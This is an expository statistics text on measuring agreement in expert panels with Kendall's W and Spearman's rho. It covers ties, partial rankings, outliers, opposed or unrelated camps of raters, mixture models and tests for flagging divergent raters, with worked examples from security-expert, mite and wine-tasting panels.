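If two people each pick a favourite from ten items at random, they will match one time in ten, and their tie-corrected W will then be 1. Two random full rankings of those items match about once in 3.6 million tries. If forty experts name the same favourite, chance is not a plausible explanation, but their answers still give no information about the order of the other nine items. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* makes the related point that concordance measures raters' agreement, "not the interest of what they agree on".

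The uncorrected W measures roughly how well the panel agrees on a complete order, and the corrected W measures how well it agrees on the distinctions its members drew. If every rater broke ties at random, forty raters who all agreed on which items belonged in each half would have a W of about 0.76, and forty who agreed only on a favourite would have a W of about 0.29 (own calculations). These are close to the uncorrected values of 0.76 and 0.27. A study with many ties should report both the corrected and the uncorrected W.

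### Raters who tie less weigh more

Without ties, W is the average of the full m × m table of rhos between the m raters, including the 1s on the diagonal. With ties, the corrected W gives more weight to raters who make more distinctions. Let A be the sum of the squared distances of a rater's ranks from the mean rank. To get W, each rho in the table is multiplied by the square root of the product of the two raters' As, and the sum of the results is divided by m times the sum of the As.

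When ties are few, the different ways of calculating W give nearly the same result. In Legendre's example of four mite species ranking ten sites, one species has two tied sites and another has three. The six rhos have a mean of 0.253, which the usual formula converts to a W of 0.440. The corrected W is 0.442, and the uncorrected one is 0.438 (own calculation). The corrected W is slightly higher than the W from the mean rho because it gives slightly less weight to the species with three tied sites, which disagrees with the others.

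The gap can be larger in a panel whose members use the scale very differently. Suppose twenty raters rank all ten items and have a mean rho of 0.6 with one another. Another twenty only name a favourite, and have a mean rho of 0.1 with one another and 0.2 with the first twenty. The plain average of the table is 0.29, but the corrected W is 0.34 because the raters who gave full rankings dominate W (own calculation). In such a panel, computing the mean pairwise rho directly is better than converting it from W.

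### Raters who score every item the same

A rater who gives all ten items the same score gives each a midrank of 5.5, which is also the mean rank. Rho with any other rater is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. W is still defined if other raters distinguish between items, but the flat ratings lower it. If thirty raters give identical full rankings and ten give flat ratings, W is 0.75 with the correction for ties and 0.56 without it, while every rho that can be calculated is 1 (own calculations).

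A rater who gives every item the same score may have judged the items equal or may not have tried. Researchers who drop such raters should report how many they dropped. If they drop ten of forty raters, for example, and report only the W for the other thirty, readers won't know that a quarter of the panel gave every item the same score.

If every rater gives every item a 4, they agree perfectly on the values, but W is undefined. When ratings are nearly this uniform, W can be low even though the raters seem to agree. One reader of Real Statistics asked why W was below 0.2 when more than 90% of the raters had given high scores. The likely reason, as in the earlier Delphi example, is that the raters scored all the items about equally high, so there was little difference in rank to agree on.

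### Coarse scales

The tie correction corrects the coefficient's maximum value, but it cannot recover distinctions that the raters never recorded. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (2024) tested the effect of coarse scales by simulating continuous data and grouping them into ten or five levels. Spearman correlations on ten levels were close to those on the continuous data, and those on five levels were slightly smaller.

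If two raters' underlying judgements follow a bell curve and have a rho of 0.68, reducing them to "above average" and "below average" lowers rho to 0.49 (own calculation). This is a favourable case because the split puts equal numbers of observations in each level, whereas raters often crowd their scores into one or two steps. A low rho on a coarse scale may therefore understate how similar the raters' opinions are.

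In Miller and colleagues' first exercise, six experts ranked ten attack scenarios, then rated the difficulty of each step of an attack as low, medium or high. The researchers found three answers too few for a detailed analysis. In the main exercise, the experts instead drew an ellipse on a scale from 0 to 100, with a wider ellipse indicating less certainty.

Ties still occurred on the finer scale. One expert in group D gave two of the five steps in one attack the same range, 30 to 50. Many more ties appeared when the researchers scored each attack by its hardest step, as some experts had suggested, because the attacks shared steps. Six of the ten scenarios required the attacker to overcome the same security restrictions on the user's computer. If an expert considered that step the hardest of all, those six scenarios received the same score.

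To reduce the ties, the researchers used a weighted average that gives harder steps more weight. In an attack with five steps, the weights were 5/15 for the hardest step, 4/15 for the next, and so on down to 1/15. The expert above's ratings for the steps of one attack were 70, 40, 40, 25 and 20.5, using the midpoint of each range. Their weighted average is 46.7 (own calculation), compared with a maximum of 70. For group D's four experts, rankings based on this average had a mean rho of 0.864 with the experts' own rankings of the scenarios. A plain average did nearly as well, at 0.836.

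### Partial rankings

When raters rank only some of the items, the researcher has to decide what the gaps mean. Romano and colleagues describe three conventions, using the example of a person who chooses the three most trusted of seven information sources. If the person also puts the three in order, the conventions count different numbers of the 21 pairs of sources (own calculation):

| Convention | When it fits | Pairs counted |
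|---|---|---|
| Unranked items are missing | The rater did not evaluate them, like films the rater has not seen | 3 |
| Unranked items tie for last place | Leaving an item out is a judgement that it is worse, and the rater sees the rest as equal | 21 |
| Unranked items are below the ranked ones, in an unknown order | The rater was asked only for the best few | 15 |

The usual approach with W is to give the unranked items midranks, which follows the second convention. For a top-three list this assumes too much, because the person never said that the other four sources were equally trustworthy. It also makes the panel's result depend partly on how often raters listed an item. Romano and colleagues show that the second and third conventions lead to the same consensus ranking if ties are not allowed in that ranking. If ties are allowed, the second convention favours tying the items that few raters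 listed.

Treating unranked items as missing is often impractical for short lists. If two raters each pick three of ten items at random, they will have fewer than two items in common 82% of the time (own calculation), and rho needs at least two. With longer lists, the generalised method in the R function *KendallW* can work from the rhos that remain. Real Statistics gives simpler advice to a reader whose Delphi panel had nine judges and eleven items, with three judges who skipped some items. It suggests keeping only the six complete rankings, dropping some items, or filling the gaps if the reason for them is known, for example by ranking an item last if a judge left it out because he hated it.

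### Emond and Mason's tau-x

Emond and Mason proposed tau-x in 2002. It treats ties as opinions instead of correcting for them. A rater's score for each ordered pair of items is 1 if the rater places the first item ahead of or tied with the second, and -1 if behind. Tau-x is the sum of the products of the two raters' scores over all ordered pairs, divided by n(n - 1). *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) notes that it equals Kendall's tau when there are no ties.

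Tau-x also corresponds to John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's distance between rankings. Each pair of items that the raters put in opposite orders adds 2 to the distance, and each pair that only one of them ties adds 1. A pair that both tie adds nothing, because tau-x treats a shared tie as agreement. The formula is tau-x = 1 - 2 × distance/(n(n - 1)). Tau-x is defined even for a rater who ties everything, and it equals 0 between that rater and any ranking without ties.

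Whether shared ties should count as agreement depends on what the raters meant by them. Suppose two raters name different favourites among ten items and tie the rest. Their rho is -0.11, but their tau-x is 0.60 because it counts the 28 of 45 pairs that both raters tied as agreement (own calculations). If both raters compared those items and found them equal, 0.60 is a fair description. If they were only asked for a favourite, the agreement results from the questionnaire's format.

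Hurley (2025), in *Completing and studentising Spearman's correlation in the presence of ties*, builds a new correlation coefficient from Emond and Mason's scores. Hurley argues that ties undermine the statistical theory behind rho because tied observations no longer supply independent information. In simulations on data with many extreme values, the new coefficient's intervals were about as accurate as they should be. The criticism applies to standard errors and tests based on that theory. Rho on midranks can still describe how similar two rankings are, and a permutation test can assess rho's significance without the theory.

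## Extreme scores, dissenting raters and divided panels

Converting scores to ranks limits the effect of a rater who gives one item an extreme score, but not of a rater who puts the whole list in an unusual order. A panel can also be split into two camps without W or the rater-panel correlations showing it.

### Extreme scores

Suppose two raters estimate the cost of ten kinds of attack, in thousands of pounds, and both answer 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Pearson's correlation and rho are both 1. If the second rater then types 700 instead of 70 for the seventh attack, Pearson's correlation falls to 0.31 but rho falls only to 0.93. The error moves that attack from seventh to tenth place in the second rater's ranking and shifts three others by one place each. Typing 7,000 would lower Pearson's correlation to 0.19 but leave rho at 0.93, because the attack would still rank tenth (own calculations).

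Ranking also limits how far one rater can move the panel's mean. If forty raters gave identical estimates except for the extra zero, the seventh attack's mean would rise from 70 to about 86, above the eighth attack's 80. But one rater can move an item's mean rank by at most 9/40, or about 0.23 of a place.

Croux and Dehon (2010), in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures*, studied this resistance formally. An influence function describes how much a tiny share of bad observations changes a statistic, depending on where they lie. For Pearson's correlation it has no upper limit, but for rho and Kendall's tau it does. They also simulated pairs of variables with a true correlation of 0.8 and replaced some observations with outliers, which were five standard deviations too high on one variable and five too low on the other. The table shows the typical error in samples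 of 100 (converted from the published mean squared errors, after a rescaling that makes the three coefficients comparable):

| Share of outliers | Pearson | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

One outlier in a hundred severely distorts Pearson's correlation and hardly affects rho, but outliers that make up 5% or 10% of the data distort rho too. This matters for expert panels because one score in a list of ten is 10% of the data. If the second rater had typed 1,000 instead of 10 for the cheapest attack, that attack would have moved from first to tenth place, and rho would have fallen to 0.45 (own calculation).

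Ranking helps much less when the outliers are not extreme. Croux and Dehon also replaced 10% of the observations with points that looked ordinary on each variable but came from a population with the opposite correlation. The typical error was then about 0.10 for both rho and Pearson's correlation, and 0.08 for tau.

### One rater's effect on W

A rater who reverses the panel's order still uses each rank from 1 to n once, so none of the ranks looks extreme. The effect on W depends on the size of the panel. Reversing one rater's order changes the sign of that rater's m - 1 rhos with the others, which are a share 2/m of all the pairs. If the rater had agreed with the others as well as the average member did, the mean pairwise rho is multiplied by 1 - 4/m. A rater who answers at random has an average rho of zero with the others, which does half as much damage. For a panel with a mean pairwise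 rho of 0.45 (own calculations):

| Panel | W | W if one rater answers at random | W if one rater reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 raters | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 40 raters | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

A single expert who misreads the instructions can nearly halve W in the panel of six, but the same mistake lowers it by 0.04 in the panel of forty, which is less than the margin of error from the choice of experts.

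Several dissenters together matter even in a large panel. If k raters reverse the order, then on average

W = r(1 - 2k/m)² + (1 - r)/m,

where r is the mean pairwise rho before the reversal. With r at 0.45 and forty raters, five reversals lower W from 0.46 to 0.27, and ten lower it to 0.13 (own calculations).

The thirty-nine security experts show a milder version of this. Removing only the expert with the lowest rho would raise W from about 0.46 to 0.49. Removing all five experts with a rho below 0.3, or 13% of the panel, would raise it to about 0.60, from moderate to fairly strong agreement (own calculations from the published rhos). Removing the members who agree least raises W in almost any panel, so the increase does not show that the five were mistaken. Deciding whether any one of them is a true outlier takes a separate test.

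### Opposed camps

Suppose that a share p of the raters give one order and the rest give its exact reverse. On every item, the two camps lie equally far from the mean rank on opposite sides, so the panel's mean keeps only 2p - 1 of that distance. W is a ratio of variances, so

W = (2p - 1)².

If 32 of 40 raters give the same ranking and the other 8 give its exact reverse, W is 0.36. If the panel splits 20 to 20, W is 0, even though the raters within each group still agree perfectly.

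When the camps are unequal, the rater-panel correlations show the split. In the 32-8 panel, they are 1 for the majority and -1 for the minority. With a 21-19 split, W is only 0.0025, but the correlations are still 1 and -1. If two members of that majority changed sides, the other 38 raters' correlations would change sign. At 20-20, every item has the same mean rank, so the correlations are undefined.

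A W far below its chance value of 1/m is a warning sign. Forty random rankings of ten items would produce a W as low as 0.0025 less than once in 2,000 times (own calculation). The usual significance test detects only high values of W, so it would indicate only that the panel shows no agreement.

That result does not separate two opposed halves from a panel with no pattern at all. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, discuss the same problem in voting. A common agreement index averages the size of the majority's lead over all pairs of candidates. It is 0 when half the voters reverse the other half's order, and also when every possible order is equally common. They propose a separate polarization index, which works as follows for a panel:

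1. Find the one ranking with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings. The distance between two rankings is the number of item pairs that they put in opposite orders.
2. Find the two rankings with the smallest total distance when each rater counts only the distance to the nearer one.
3. Subtract the second total from the first, and divide by mn(n - 1)/4, the largest value the first total can take.

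The index is 1 for two equal and opposed camps and 0 for a unanimous panel. For the 32-8 panel it is 0.4 (own calculation). The exact rankings are hard to compute in general, but organisers can restrict the search to rankings that the raters gave. Forty raters give only 780 pairs of rankings to try, and Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the lowest total among these pairs is at most twice the true minimum.

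The index can be above 0 even when a panel has no camps. It is 0.232 when all possible orders of eight candidates are equally common, because two reference rankings always fit scattered opinions better than one.

### Unrelated camps

Camps need not be opposed. Engineers might rank attacks by technical difficulty and managers by the resources an attacker needs, and the two orders might have nothing to do with each other. Suppose forty raters form two equal camps, each with an identical order inside it and a rho of 0 between them. The table compares this panel with a united one in which every pair of raters agrees moderately (own calculations):

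| Measure | Two unrelated camps | One united panel |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean pairwise rho | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Each rater's correlation with the mean ranks | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Each rater's leave-one-out correlation | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Panel reliability | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise rhos | 380 pairs at 1 and 400 at 0 | 780 pairs near 0.49 |

Only the last row differs. The first panel's mean ranking is highly reliable, but it matches neither camp's view. An item that one camp ranks first and the other tenth gets a mean rank of 5.5, the same as an item that everybody considers average.

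The pattern is less clear in real data because two unrelated rankings of ten items often have a rho of 0.3 or -0.3 by chance. A single cell in the table of pairwise correlations is therefore weak evidence that two raters agree or disagree. Sorting the raters into groups makes camps visible as blocks of high correlations.

### Why significance tests miss camps

Legendre simulated panels with two or three groups of judges to see whether tests of W could detect the groups. Besides the overall test, he tested each judge separately by shuffling only that judge's ranks and checking whether W fell.

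In one simulation, 25 judges ranked 50 objects. Two groups of ten judges each agreed internally, but the two groups' rankings were unrelated, and the other five judges ranked independently. The overall test detected agreement every time, and the separate tests of each judge found that nearly all members of both groups agreed with others. But the separate tests could not show which group a judge belonged to.

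Agreement was harder to detect when the groups opposed each other. In a panel of 25 judges with groups of ten, five and five, Legendre set the correlation at 0.5 within groups and -0.3 between them. The separate tests detected the members of the large group but missed those of both small ones. This is because a member of the large group has a mean correlation of 0.06 with the other 24 judges, while a member of a small group, with four allies and 15 opponents, has a mean of -0.10 (own calculations). In a panel of ten judges with groups of three, three and two, even the overall test failed to detect agreement when the correlation between groups was -0.3.

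A panel can also have a high W and still split over a single question. Baron, Batsios and colleagues (2026), in *Development and consensus-based validation of a comprehensive population survey instrument*, ran a three-round Delphi survey with 26 experts on a questionnaire about crisis preparedness in German municipalities. Of the fourteen blocks of questions, the one on cooperation between civilians and the military had the highest final W, at 0.41. Yet the panel had divided over one question in that block, about deploying the German armed forces without an explicit civilian request. Military and government members rated its relevance at a median of 4 to 5 out of 5, while church and lay members rated it at 2 to 3.

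Baron and colleagues attribute the high W to strong agreement on order within each cluster. But the panel-wide W mixes agreement within clusters with agreement between them, so only a separate W for each cluster could confirm this. They found the split by checking the spread of answers to each question, which is useful in any panel.

### Groups known in advance

If organisers suspect that the panel is divided by profession or employer, they can compare the mean rho within groups with the mean rho between groups. The security experts agreed hardly more within their groups than across the whole panel, so if there were camps, they did not follow group membership. Camps that cut across the groups would not show up in this comparison.

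Statisticians have been developing formal tests for comparing two groups of judges since the 1970s. Panda, Paranjpe and Gore (2018), in *Measuring Intergroup Agreement and Disagreement*, review these tests and propose a single index, the cube root of the product of agreement within the first group, agreement within the second and agreement in the two combined. The index is high only if all three values are fairly high, but one moderate value does not lower it much. For the two unrelated camps, with the mean pairwise rho as the measure of agreement, the three values are 1, 1 and 0.49, and the index is 0.79 (own calculation). The index therefore hides the split between the camps, which would be clear if the three values were reported separately.

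The guide *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* recommends at least 15 to 20 people in each group that researchers want to compare, so a panel of forty is large enough for two groups. The seven groups of security experts, with four to eight members each, were much too small by this standard.

### Clustering and principal components

When the groups are not known in advance, analysts can look for them by clustering the raters' rankings. Agglomerative clustering starts with each rater alone and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. K-means assigns each rater to the nearest of a chosen number of group averages, recalculates the averages and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

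Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of the raters' rankings that captures the most variance, then the best remaining combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It separates the panels that W confuses (own calculations):

- **United panel with a W of 0.50.** The first component captures about half of the variance. With ten items there are only eight other components, and they share the rest, at about 6% each on average.
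- **Two unrelated camps.** The first two components capture half of the variance each.
- **Two opposed camps of 20.** The first component captures all of the variance even though W is 0, and the two camps have opposite signs on it.

Legendre applied these methods to the full set of mite data, where W was only 0.07 over all 35 species. A plot of the principal components and the clustering methods showed the same two groups, of 24 and 11 species. W was 0.31 in the larger group and 0.29 in the smaller. The mean rho between species from different groups was about -0.24 (own calculation, approximate because of ties), so the overall W was low partly because the two groups were negatively correlated.

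Some of the rise in W is automatic, because the methods group species that agree with one another. Stronger evidence comes from measurements that the clustering did not use. Legendre summed the abundances of the 20 species that clearly belonged to the larger group. Site conditions such as water content explained 73% of the variation in that sum, compared with 13% for the sum of all 35 species. In an expert panel, the members' professions or written reasons could serve as a similar check.

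Clustering methods return groups whether or not any exist. Legendre chose the number of groups with the Calinski-Harabasz criterion, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them. In data without any groups, this criterion is highest for two groups, so a maximum at two is weak evidence of a real split. Legendre accepted the split because the criterion was much larger for two groups than for three or more. A better safeguard is to simulate many panels whose raters share one underlying order and that have the same W as the real panel, cluster them, and check whether the real groups are more distinct.

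### Mixture models for rankings

A mixture model treats the panel as a blend of several groups, each with its own consensus ranking, and estimates the groups and the rankings together. The most common building block is the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from the consensus. In the version for Spearman's rho, the probability of a ranking is

exp(-theta × D) / Z,

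where D is the sum of squared rank differences between the ranking and the consensus, theta measures how tightly the raters cluster around the consensus, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If theta is 0.05, a ranking that swaps two neighbouring items is about 10% less likely than the consensus itself (own calculation).

Crispino, Mollica and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, fit such mixtures by repeating two steps:

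1. Using the current estimates, calculate the probability that each rater belongs to each group.
2. For each group, average the raters' ranks, weighted by those probabilities, and re-rank the averages to get a new consensus. Then update theta and the group's share of the panel.

Re-ranking the mean ranks therefore gives the best estimate of the consensus in this model, although it loses information when the result is used as a reference for individual raters. A criterion that weighs the quality of the fit against the number of groups then determines how many groups to keep.

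Crispino and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated panels close to the size of an expert panel, with 50 raters, ten items and one true group. It found a single group in 87 of 100 panels and reported camps that did not exist in the other 13. Their tests with two to four real groups used 2,000 rankings of 25 items, so they are weak evidence of how the procedure would perform with forty raters. In those tests it almost always found the right number of groups, but when the groups were hard to separate it put up to 13.5% of the rankings in the wrong one.

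The R package *MSmix* (2024) fits these models, including to partial rankings. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) estimates the number of groups along with the other parameters, so it needs no separate rule for choosing that number. On a set of film ratings, its model clearly found two groups, where an ordinary mixture had given an ambiguous result.

### The Judgment of Paris

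The 1976 Paris wine tasting shows how hard it is to interpret camps in a small panel. In *Wine Stars & Bars*, Bodington (2025) calculated a W of 0.43 for the ten white wines, which he interprets as some but not strong consensus. He also published the correlations between all eleven tasters' scores.

Five tasters (Villaine, Khan, Millot, Oliver and Vernat) form a clear block in the table. Their mean correlation is 0.82 with one another but only 0.09 with Dovaz, Gallagher and Spurrier, who have a mean correlation of 0.37 among themselves. The remaining three tasters fall in between (own calculations). The panel looks more like a core of five and a scattered rest than like two camps.

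Bodington attributes the low correlations of Gallagher and Spurrier to their role as organisers who never planned to include their own scores. This does not explain why Dovaz agreed with the core no better than Gallagher did. Agreement within the core may not reflect shared taste. Bodington notes that the correlation between Oliver and Vernat was 1.00 and that, according to a book on the tasting, the judges discussed the wines while scoring.

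Bodington ranks the wines with a Plackett-Luce model, which treats each judge as choosing a favourite, then a favourite from the remaining wines, and so on. The model gives Meursault Charmes a 27% chance of being a judge's first choice and the official winner, Chateau Montelena, 24%. Montelena had the most spread-out scores of the ten wines. Because the model uses one set of probabilities for all the judges, it cannot show whether that spread came from random scoring or from groups of judges with different tastes.

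Two of Bodington's earlier articles address this in part. *Testing a Mixture of Rank Preference Models on Judges' Scores* (Bodington, 2015) used a mixture model to estimate what proportion of the scores at Paris looked random, and derived an order from the preferences that the tasters seemed to share. That order correlated highly with the order from summed ranks. *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) added a third component for personal tastes that are consistent but not shared. To separate these tastes from random scoring, judges must taste the same wine more than once without knowing it, as they did in the data for the 2017 article. Most expert panels rank their items only once, so they cannot separate the two.

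## Flagging individual raters who diverge

To find unusual panel members, researchers often flag raters whose correlation falls below a fixed cut-off. Miller and colleagues used a rho of 0.3, which identified five of their thirty-nine security experts. But each expert ranked only ten scenarios, so an expert who broadly shares the panel's view can fall below 0.3 by chance.

### The precision of one rater's rho

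A rater's rho is calculated from n pairs of ranks, one for each item, so estimating it more precisely requires more items. Adding raters makes the panel's mean ranking more stable, but the mean of forty rankings is already stable, so this adds almost nothing to the precision of one person's rho.

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's z-transformation, which *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) calls the best-known approximation. It converts a correlation r into

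z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 - r)).

Correlations bunch together near 1, and Fisher's z transformation stretches that end of the scale so that the sampling error is about the same across the range. For Pearson's correlation, the variance of z is about 1/(n - 3). For rho, researchers commonly use 1.06/(n - 3), from a 1957 article by Fieller, Hartley and Pearson. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) compares intervals with and without the transformation in simulations and recommends using it for rank correlations.

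For a rho of 0.3 over ten items, z is 0.31 and its standard error is √(1.06/7), or 0.39. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives -0.45 and 1.07, which convert back to rhos of -0.42 and 0.79. The expert's underlying correlation with the panel could therefore be anywhere from moderately negative to strong. The interval narrows slowly as the list grows (own calculations):

| Items | 95% interval for an observed rho of 0.3 |
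|---|---|
| 10 | -0.42 to 0.79 |
| 20 | -0.18 to 0.66 |
| 40 | -0.02 to 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.47 |

Simulations also show that rho is imprecise when it is based on only ten items. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) drew samples of ten from count data and built 95% intervals for rho by resampling. When the true correlation was 0.5 or less, the intervals were on average more than 1 wide in nearly every case, although rho can only range from -1 to 1. *Concentration inequalities for the sample correlation coefficient* (2024) simulated 10,000 correlations from samples of ten and concluded that small samples make it difficult to recognise uncorrelated variables. In the security exercise, someone ranking the scenarios at random would have had more than a one-in-five chance of a rho above 0.3 (own calculation).

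Short lists also bias rho towards zero. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) gives a formula for the average rho in a small sample. If the true rho is 0.79, the average rho over ten items is about 0.73 (own calculation from the formula).

### Testing the cut-off of 0.3

On Fisher's z scale, the thirty-nine published rhos have a mean of 0.98 (equivalent to a rho of 0.75) and a standard deviation of 0.50. If all the experts had the same underlying correlation with the panel, sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.39, and a spread as large as 0.50 would occur in fewer than one panel in a hundred. Some of the differences between the experts are therefore probably real, but about three fifths of the variation is noise (a variance of 0.151 out of a total of 0.249; own calculations).

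Because the noise is so large, the most extreme values are probably exaggerated. A common remedy is to shrink each value towards the panel's mean in proportion to the share of the variance that is real, here 39%. The lowest expert's z of -0.17 is 1.15 below the mean, and 39% of 1.15 is 0.45. The shrunk z is therefore 0.98 - 0.45 = 0.53, which is a rho of about 0.49. The table gives the results for the five experts below the cut-off (own calculations):

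| Published rho | 95% interval | Shrunk estimate | Chance that the underlying rho is below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.16 | -0.73 to 0.54 | 0.49 | 18% |
| -0.02 | -0.65 to 0.63 | 0.53 | 12% |
| 0.05 | -0.61 to 0.67 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 0.21 | -0.50 to 0.75 | 0.59 | 6% |
| 0.28 | -0.44 to 0.78 | 0.61 | 5% |

The probabilities in the last column add up to about 0.5, so under this model probably none of the five, or at most one, has an underlying correlation below 0.3. All five probably agree with the panel less than the average expert does, but much more than their published rhos suggest.

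The cut-off also separates experts who hardly differ. The expert with a rho of 0.28 fell below it and an expert with 0.32 did not, a difference equivalent to three swaps of neighbouring scenarios. An expert whose underlying correlation was exactly 0.3 would fall below the cut-off in only about half of such exercises (own calculations).

These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- **The ten scenarios are a random sample of similar ones.** The experts chose them as the most important attacks, so they may not be. All the experts also ranked the same ten, so any peculiarity of the list affects their rhos in similar ways and spreads them apart less. This would make 0.39 too high.
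- **The noise is the same at every level of correlation.** For strong correlations it is probably larger. De Winter and colleagues simulated bell-shaped data with a true Pearson correlation of 0.8 and found that the standard deviation of rho was up to 18% higher than that of Pearson's correlation. A formula by Bonett and Wright (2000) raises the noise in the security study from 0.39 to about 0.43. Noise would then explain nearly three quarters of the variance, and chance alone would produce so large a spread in about one panel in fourteen (own calculations).
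- **The underlying correlations follow a bell curve.** If most experts agreed closely and two or three held entirely different views, shrinking would pull the dissenters too far towards the rest.

The first two errors work in opposite directions, so three fifths is a reasonable rough figure. The third assumption matters most when looking for a few true outliers, but thirty-nine values are too few to test it well.

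### Testing one judge against the others

Legendre offers a significance test for a single judge. It works like the permutation test of W, except that only one person's ranks change:

1. Compute the judge's mean rho with all the other judges.
2. Shuffle that judge's ranks at random and leave everybody else's as they are.
3. Compute the mean rho again, repeat the shuffling many times, and calculate the p-value as in the test of W.

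Shuffling a judge's ranks should make little difference to the mean rho if the ranking is unrelated to the others, but if the judge agrees with some of them, shuffling usually lowers the mean rho by destroying that agreement. The test gives the same p-value whether it uses the panel's W, the judge's contribution to W or the mean rho, because all three rise and fall together as that judge's ranks are shuffled. Testing each judge once also avoids a separate test of the judge's rho with every colleague.

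The null hypothesis is that the judge's rankings are unrelated to the others', so a small p-value is evidence that the judge agrees with at least some of them. A large p-value means only that the data have not shown any agreement, which may be because the judge differs or because the list is too short. The test therefore does not support Legendre's conclusion that a judge with a p-value above 5% "differs from most or all the other judges", or that a higher p-value means a greater difference.

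Legendre's own data show the problem. When he treated four mite species as judges of ten sites, species 13 had a p-value of 0.077, so by his rule it differs from the other three, even though its rhos with two of them were 0.56 and 0.84. When he tested the same species within its group of 24 species over all 70 sites, it was among those that agreed most closely with the others, with a p-value of 0.0001.

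When an expert panel ranks ten items, a judge's leave-one-out correlation must be about 0.55 or higher to be significant at the 5% level. Eight or nine of the thirty-nine security experts would fall short, including some whom the 0.3 cut-off did not flag. An expert whose underlying correlation with the panel was 0.5 would reach significance only about 40% of the time (own calculations). Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a judge does not belong to the panel, although passing it can confirm that the judge does.

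### Multiple testing

Checking forty raters means running forty tests. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary rater, a panel of forty ordinary raters will produce two false flags on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 87% (own calculations).

Holm's correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplying the smallest by 40, the next by 39 and so on, and stopping at the first result above 5%. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests below 5%. Legendre recommends Holm's method because the tests of different judges are not independent, and because it is less severe than multiplying every p-value by 40.

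In his test, a significant result means that the judge agrees with the others, so the correction's stricter threshold leaves more judges without proof of agreement. In the full mite data, two of the 35 species had p-values above 5% before the correction and seven did afterwards. In the security panel, about 25 or more of the 39 experts would fail the corrected test (own calculation). Treating those failures as flags would single out most of the panel.

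The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-values can be. Blanchet and Legendre's (2008) version of the test in the R package vegan shuffles 999 times by default, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Holm's correction raises this to 0.04 for a panel of forty. In a panel of more than fifty, no judge could be significant at the 0.05 level (own calculation). Running 9,999 shuffles, as Legendre did in his article, removes this limit.

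A better null hypothesis for flagging is that the rater is as close to the panel as the typical member. This test compares each expert with the mean of 0.98 on Fisher's z scale, using the noise of 0.39. Without a correction, six of the security experts would be significantly low at the 5% level, compared with about two expected by chance. Holm's correction raises the p-value of the lowest expert from 0.0016 to 0.06, so no expert would be flagged (own calculations). The panel as a whole shows signs of real differences in agreement, but the data do not confidently identify any individual expert as an outlier.

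### Careless respondents

Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who answer without reading the questions. One measure they use is the person-total correlation, which compares a respondent's answers to all the questions with the sample's average answers. It is the same as the rater-panel correlation, except that it uses scores instead of ranks.

Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, tested it in an experiment where they knew who was careless. They showed 357 conscripts a five-minute video in which an actor played a candidate for non-commissioned officer, and asked them to rate his personality on 60 questions. One group answered honestly. The researchers told a second group to lose interest for the last third of the questions, and a third group to rush through all of them without getting caught.

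Accuracy here is the probability that a randomly chosen careless respondent looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one, so guessing would score 50%. The person-total correlation reached 78% for the partly careless group and 85% for the fully careless group. Three absurd questions, such as whether the respondent had never used a computer, reached 66% and 76%.

Combining all the effective measures of carelessness flagged 73% of the fully careless respondents and 5% of the careful ones. At those rates, in a panel of forty with two careless members, an average of 1.5 careless and 1.9 careful members would be flagged (own calculation). More than half of the flags would be wrong, even with 60 questions and several measures.

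The experiment also had no group of attentive people chosen for their unusual opinions. It shows that the correlation detects careless answers, but not whether a low value can distinguish carelessness from sincere dissent. Response time might help. It detected the fully careless group even better than the person-total correlation did, at 87%, and an expert who ranks ten complex scenarios in thirty seconds has probably not considered them.

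*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes an algorithm for online ranking tasks that looks for spammers, who answer at random, and malicious annotators, who usually answer wrongly. In a ranking panel, random answers produce a rho near zero, and deliberately reversed answers produce a strongly negative rho.

### Strict and lenient examiners

Rank correlations cannot detect a rater who orders the items as everyone else does but scores them all more harshly. Examination boards worry about this because a strict examiner can fail a candidate whom a lenient one would pass. They often use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates several influences on a mark together. In its simplest form,

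log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring marks = candidate's ability - difficulty of the task - difficulty of the mark - examiner's strictness.

McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, applied this model to the clinical examination for membership of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners watched each candidate perform the same task and marked independently, so any systematic gap between their marks reflected the examiners and not the candidate. The data covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks. Differences in examiners' strictness explained 12% of the systematic variance, compared with 87% for differences between candidates and 1% for tasks. Adjusting for strictness would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates.

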